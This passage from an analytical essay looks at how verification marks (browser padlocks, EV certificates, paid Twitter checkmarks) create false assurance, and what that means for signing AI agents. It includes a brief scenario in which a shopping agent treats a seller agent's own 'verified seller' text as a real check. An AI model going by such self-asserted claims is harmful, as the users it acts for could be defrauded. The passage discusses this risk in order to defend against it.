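A shop could combine the two approaches by accepting anonymous endorsements from bots that only read pages and asking for a traceable identity at checkout. Small operators would still depend on the anchors for approval. Rescorla and Barnes want bots to need only a few endorsements to visit most websites, which is easiest to arrange with few anchors. But with fewer anchors, an honest operator loses more when one of them refuses to approve it.

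## Whether marks of verification create false assurance

False assurance is trust in a mark of verification beyond what the mark establishes. Even an issuer that checks every applicant can create it, because people may assume the issuer checked more than it did. In the calculation of net harm, false assurance counts toward *F*, the new harm that identification causes.

Marks of verification create false assurance when an issuer certifies one fact, such as that a company controls a web domain, and people infer a broader one, such as that the company is honest. An attacker who meets the issuer's requirement can then exploit the broader belief without forging anything, as some holders of TRUSTe's privacy seal did. The harm depends on how many people notice the mark and how careful they would have been without it. Browser padlocks, extended validation certificates and paid checkmarks provide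 some evidence on both points.

### The browser padlock

From the 1990s, web browsers showed a padlock beside the address of any site that used HTTPS. The padlock meant that nobody between the browser and the site could read or change the data passing between them. A dishonest site could show the padlock too, because anyone who controlled a domain could get the necessary certificate, often free.

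Phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords and card details, soon had padlocks too. The security company PhishLabs found them on about 5% of phishing sites in the third quarter of 2016 (Anderson, *49% of All Phishing Sites Have SSL Certificates and Display Green Padlock*). The share rose to 25% a year later and 49% in the third quarter of 2018 (Krebs on Security, 2018). The starting figure is uncertain, because a PhishLabs manager quoted by APWG (2018), an industry association that tracks phishing, put it below 3%. By early 2021 PhishLabs' figure was 82.7% (von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, *It builds trust with the customers*, 2022).

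Legitimate sites were also adopting HTTPS, so the rise alone doesn't show that phishers wanted the padlock. But many phishers did get their own certificates. For two of the most imitated brands, APWG reports that nearly three quarters of the phishing sites with HTTPS were on domains that attackers had registered, rather than on legitimate sites they had hacked.

In late 2016, 5% of phishing sites and roughly 50% of honest pages loaded in Chrome used HTTPS, so seeing a padlock reduced the odds that a site was fraudulent by about 90%. Five years later, with HTTPS on 82.7% of phishing sites and 95% of honest pages, a padlock reduced those odds by only about 13%. These figures mix sites with page loads, but they suggest that "look for the padlock" was reasonable advice in 2016 and nearly useless by 2021.

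In a PhishLabs survey from late 2017, more than 80% of respondents still thought the padlock meant that a site was legitimate or safe, and only 18% knew what it really meant. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues at Google later surveyed 1,880 US Chrome users. They found that 11% expected only a secure connection, while 51% thought the padlock meant that it was safe to enter data.

In an experiment within the same survey, each person saw a picture of an unfamiliar online shop with a randomly chosen version of the address bar. With the padlock, 74% said they would probably go ahead with an order, compared with 50% when there was no icon. Some of that difference may come from people being put off by the absence of an icon they were used to, and people who say they would buy something don't always do so.

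Studies differ on whether signs of HTTPS, such as the padlock, affect behaviour. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite one in which more people clicked phishing links or entered passwords on phishing sites when they saw signs of HTTPS. In another, everyone entered their bank password even though the padlock was missing. Both results could be right if the padlock reassures some people and its absence deters hardly anyone. In that case, the padlock would give users false assurance without protecting them.

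In September 2023, Google replaced Chrome's padlock with a neutral icon that opens the site's settings. The Chromium Blog post *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) gives misunderstanding of the padlock as a reason and notes that nearly all phishing sites already used HTTPS.

HTTPS did what its designers intended. In 2013 only 14% of the million most popular sites supported it, and by 2023 it protected more than 95% of the pages that Chrome loaded on Windows. Someone using a café's Wi-Fi gained that protection whether or not they understood the padlock icon. Supporters of agent identification can fairly conclude that a protocol may work even when its symbol misleads, and that the protocol can be kept without the symbol. People who trusted a phishing site because of its padlock were still worse off, though nobody knows how many there were.

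### Extended validation certificates

Extended validation (EV) certificates were supposed to identify the business running a website. The issuer checked that a legally registered company ran the site, and browsers displayed the company's name or turned the address bar green. The industry's guidelines stated that a certificate did not show that the company was trustworthy or law-abiding, but they also listed fighting phishing as a secondary purpose.

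*An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks* (Jackson, Simon and colleagues, 2007) tested the green bar on 27 people. One group read a help file and saw the green bar on genuine sites, another saw it without explanation, and a control group never saw it. Everyone judged whether 12 sites were genuine. Some fakes had lookalike addresses, such as one with two v's in place of a w. Others displayed a picture of a browser window, with a reassuring address bar, inside the web page.

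People who saw the green bar without an explanation did no better than the control group. Those who read the help file were more likely than the control group to accept the fake browser windows. The help file also described the browser's phishing warnings, and several readers assumed that any fraudulent page would trigger one.

A study this small could easily miss a modest benefit, but a much larger one also found none. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) reports that Google hid the EV display from 1% of Chrome users for two weeks and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group contained millions of browsers. People in both groups submitted forms at the same rate and were about equally willing to let Chrome fill in their card details (55.5% with the display and 55.9% without). The only clear difference across all sites was that people who saw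 the display opened the panel behind it more often, perhaps by accident.

Because the experiment took place on genuine sites, it suggests that people would treat a perfect copy without the certificate like the original. This is strong evidence that EV gave little protection, but it does little to show false assurance, because a display that people ignore can't reassure them much.

EV could have misled anyone who did rely on it. In 2017 the researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and got an EV certificate in that name, although the payments company Stripe is registered in Delaware. Bramus (2018), in *Extended Validation Is Broken*, quotes Carroll as saying this took less than an hour of work, $177 and about 48 hours of waiting. Willison (2017), in *Extended Validation is Broken*, points out that an attacker wouldn't even have needed a convincing domain,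 because Apple's Safari browser showed "Stripe, Inc" in place of the site's address. Another researcher got a certificate for a company named "Identity Verified".

Carroll's company really existed, so the issuer hadn't made a mistake in granting the certificate. It revoked the certificate in March 2018, according to Sectigo's *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate*. The country shown beside a company's name could in principle expose some attacks of this kind. Thompson and colleagues showed people login pages for PayPal or HSBC, some with the wrong country in the EV display. The wrong country made no detectable difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in, and at most 8% of any group mentioned it.

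Chrome and Firefox moved the company name out of the address bar in 2019. Chromium, the project behind Chrome, said the display didn't protect users as intended and could show confusing names. In *Intent to Ship*, Hofmann (2019) gave similar reasons for Firefox and added that nobody had fixed the problem of duplicate names in the 18 months since researchers demonstrated it.

One defender of EV certificates answered that sites with them suffered less phishing, and Rudenberg (2019) asked in the same discussion for the specific research. Even if the claim was true, the difference might only reflect who bought the certificates. Phishers also had little reason to pay for a display if victims wouldn't notice its absence.

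### Paid checkmarks

Twitter's blue checkmark used to mean that the company had confirmed a prominent account belonged to the person or organisation it named. In November 2022, Twitter began selling an identical-looking mark for $7.99 a month without checking buyers' identities. Impostors bought it within hours. One posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free, and the real company had to apologise for the confusion. Twitter stopped selling the mark within days and resumed in December, with a review of each account and a separate gold mark for companies.

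People had always misunderstood the padlock, but they were right about the checkmark until Twitter changed what it meant. The change immediately made their old belief false, and they could not see this from the mark's appearance.

On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X (formerly Twitter) €120 million, the first fine under the EU's Digital Services Act. The Commission found that X's checkmark deceived users because anyone could pay for "verified" status. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) lists this as one of three breaches. The others concerned X's advertising records and researchers' access to data, so the size of the fine does not reflect the checkmark alone. *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (UKE, 2025) explains that the law doesn't require platforms to verify their users but prohibits them from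 falsely suggesting that they have.

X and Musk appealed the fine to the EU's General Court in February 2026 (The Record, *Musk and X launch legal appeal against EU's record €120 million fine*). In July the Commission accepted X's plan for complying with the law (EUbusiness, *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). The appeal continued, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support the appeal. The department accused the Commission of regulatory overreach, and the Commission said it would defend the fine in court (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

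The Commission warned that the checkmark could expose people to scams, but it is hard to say how much money people lost because of it. In *Renting credibility*, written for the European consumer organisation BEUC, Samyn and Rossetti (2026) argue that scammers exploit confusion about the mark's new meaning. They think the main danger is how X's algorithm treats accounts that have it. X gives paying subscribers' replies more prominence, so a scammer's mark can affect even people who never look at it.

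### What changes when software reads the mark

Software that checks an agent's signature doesn't infer from it that the agent is honest, as a shopper might. But a person decides what the software does after a successful check, and that person can make the shopper's mistake. If a site owner writes a rule that lets every signed agent skip the fraud checks, the rule wrongly treats a signature as proof of honesty, and the software will apply it to every visit, even when a person would have become suspicious.

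Cloudflare's plan to let site owners cover all signed agents with a single rule makes this mistake easier. But a careful owner could use the rule only to exempt signed agents from one crude filter, and keep all the checks at checkout.

The evidence about agents from 2025 and 2026 is mostly indirect. The attackers who used a popular agent's name at an online marketplace presumably expected it to help them, but all their sign-ins failed, so the case doesn't show that the marketplace had relaxed its checks. Nobody appears to have measured whether site owners check agents less carefully once the agents sign their requests.

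### When relaxed checks let more abuse through

Supporters of identification want a shop's fraud team to spend less time on signed agents so that it can spend more on the rest. This is also how false assurance would do most of its damage, since the shop will miss more abuse by signed agents. Whether the shop gains overall depends on *r*, the share of abusive agents that carry an identity. If "gain" is the rise in the share of abuse it catches among unidentified agents, and "loss" is the fall among identified ones, the shop catches more abuse in total only if:

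***r* < gain / (gain + loss)**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents place 200 abusive orders a month and a shop catches 80% of them, missing 40. The shop then relaxes its checks on identified agents and uses the time saved to check unidentified agents more closely. Its catch rate falls to 30% for identified agents and rises to 90% for unidentified ones. Because the drop is 50 percentage points and the rise is 10, the shop misses fewer abusive orders only if *r*, the share of abusive orders placed by identified agents, is below about 17%.

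| Abusive orders that carry an identity | Abusive orders missed each month (40 before the change) |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| 5% | 26 |
| 17% | 40 |
| 43% | 72 |

The last row uses the estimated share of US robocalls that arrived with an attestation in August 2026. The share for AI agents may differ, but this figure isn't absurd for an established scheme.

A shop that already catches most abuse could lose more than it gains. If it catches 80%, it could gain at most 20 points. Even with that gain, a loss of 50 points would make the change backfire if *r* exceeded 29%. The shop also can't safely rely on a value of *r* measured beforehand, because relaxing the checks gives attackers a new reason to get an identity.

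### Buyers and other agents

False assurance is harder to avoid when people see the mark themselves. Suppose someone registers a company with almost the same name as a well-known bank, and its "verified agent" phones the bank's customers. The information verified about the agent could be accurate, and the customers could still hand over their savings. Any scheme that relies on company registration has this weakness, including the one Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose.

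But the registration might help the police afterwards by leading them to a company and perhaps to its owner, even if no customer ever sees a badge. This is a good reason to give the identity to services and investigators but not advertise it to the public.

Agents that deal with other agents could make a mistake like the one Jackson and colleagues studied. In their experiment, 63% of people accepted the fake browser windows because they mistook a picture drawn by the attacker for part of their own browser. A shopping agent that reads "verified seller" in another agent's message may likewise treat the seller's own words as the result of a check. To prevent this, the software around the shopping agent should check the signature itself and report the result somewhere the seller can't write to.

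The shopping agent could still infer too much from a genuine verification result. A language model may well associate the word "verified" with honesty, since people do. The agent's operator can limit the damage by deciding in advance what a valid signature allows the agent to do. For example, the agent might be allowed to ask for a price but not to pay more than £50.

### Designs that reduce the risk

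Thompson and colleagues recommend active warnings about danger over passive signs of safety. Jackson and colleagues' results support this. People accepted sites with lookalike addresses 48% of the time when the browser showed no warning, and 11% of the time when it warned that the page was suspicious. The participants knew they were looking for fakes, so the effect in ordinary browsing may be smaller.

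The browser showed that warning because it had found something suspicious, not because a certificate was missing. The result therefore supports warning about likely impersonation more than warning about every unidentified agent. A site could check visitors that claim a known agent's name, and could also warn when a new operator's name closely resembles a famous company's. Warnings about similar names would be useful long before most agents have an identity.

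Warning people about an agent only because it lacks a mark requires much wider adoption of the mark. From January 2017, Chrome marked pages without HTTPS as not secure only if they collected passwords or card details, as Chromium Blog's *Moving Towards a More Secure Web* (2016) announced. It extended the warning to other pages later. A similar warning for agents would now apply to nearly all the honest ones, and people who see a warning that often will soon ignore it.

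Warnings also change what attackers do. PhishLabs' chief technology officer told Krebs on Security that Chrome's "Not secure" label was one reason for the rise in phishing sites with HTTPS. A warning system can also create false assurance when it shows no warning, as it did for participants in Jackson and colleagues' study who had read the help file.

Explaining the mark more fully may not help much. After the shop experiment, von Zezschwitz and colleagues showed people a panel stating that the connection was secure. Among those who had noticed that there was no padlock or other icon, only 17% had been willing to order, but 78% responded favourably after seeing the panel. The panel was accurate but contained no information about whether the shop was honest. People seem to have wanted to know whether to trust the shop, and to have treated the secure connection as an answer.

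Issuers can at least avoid Twitter's mistake by changing the mark whenever they change the checks behind it. An agent's identity could include a version number for the issuer's policy, and a shop could accept only the versions it has reviewed. If the issuer stopped checking company documents, its new identities would carry a new number. A person would probably overlook the change, but the shop's software would reject those identities under its existing rule.

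A shop can also keep checking a random sample of signed agents as thoroughly as it checks everyone else. Suppose it receives 2,000 signed orders a month and examines 100 of them. If 5% of signed orders are abusive, the sample will contain about five, with a less than 1% chance of containing none. If only 1% are abusive, the sample will contain none more than a third of the time, so a small shop would need to combine several months of results or share them with other shops.
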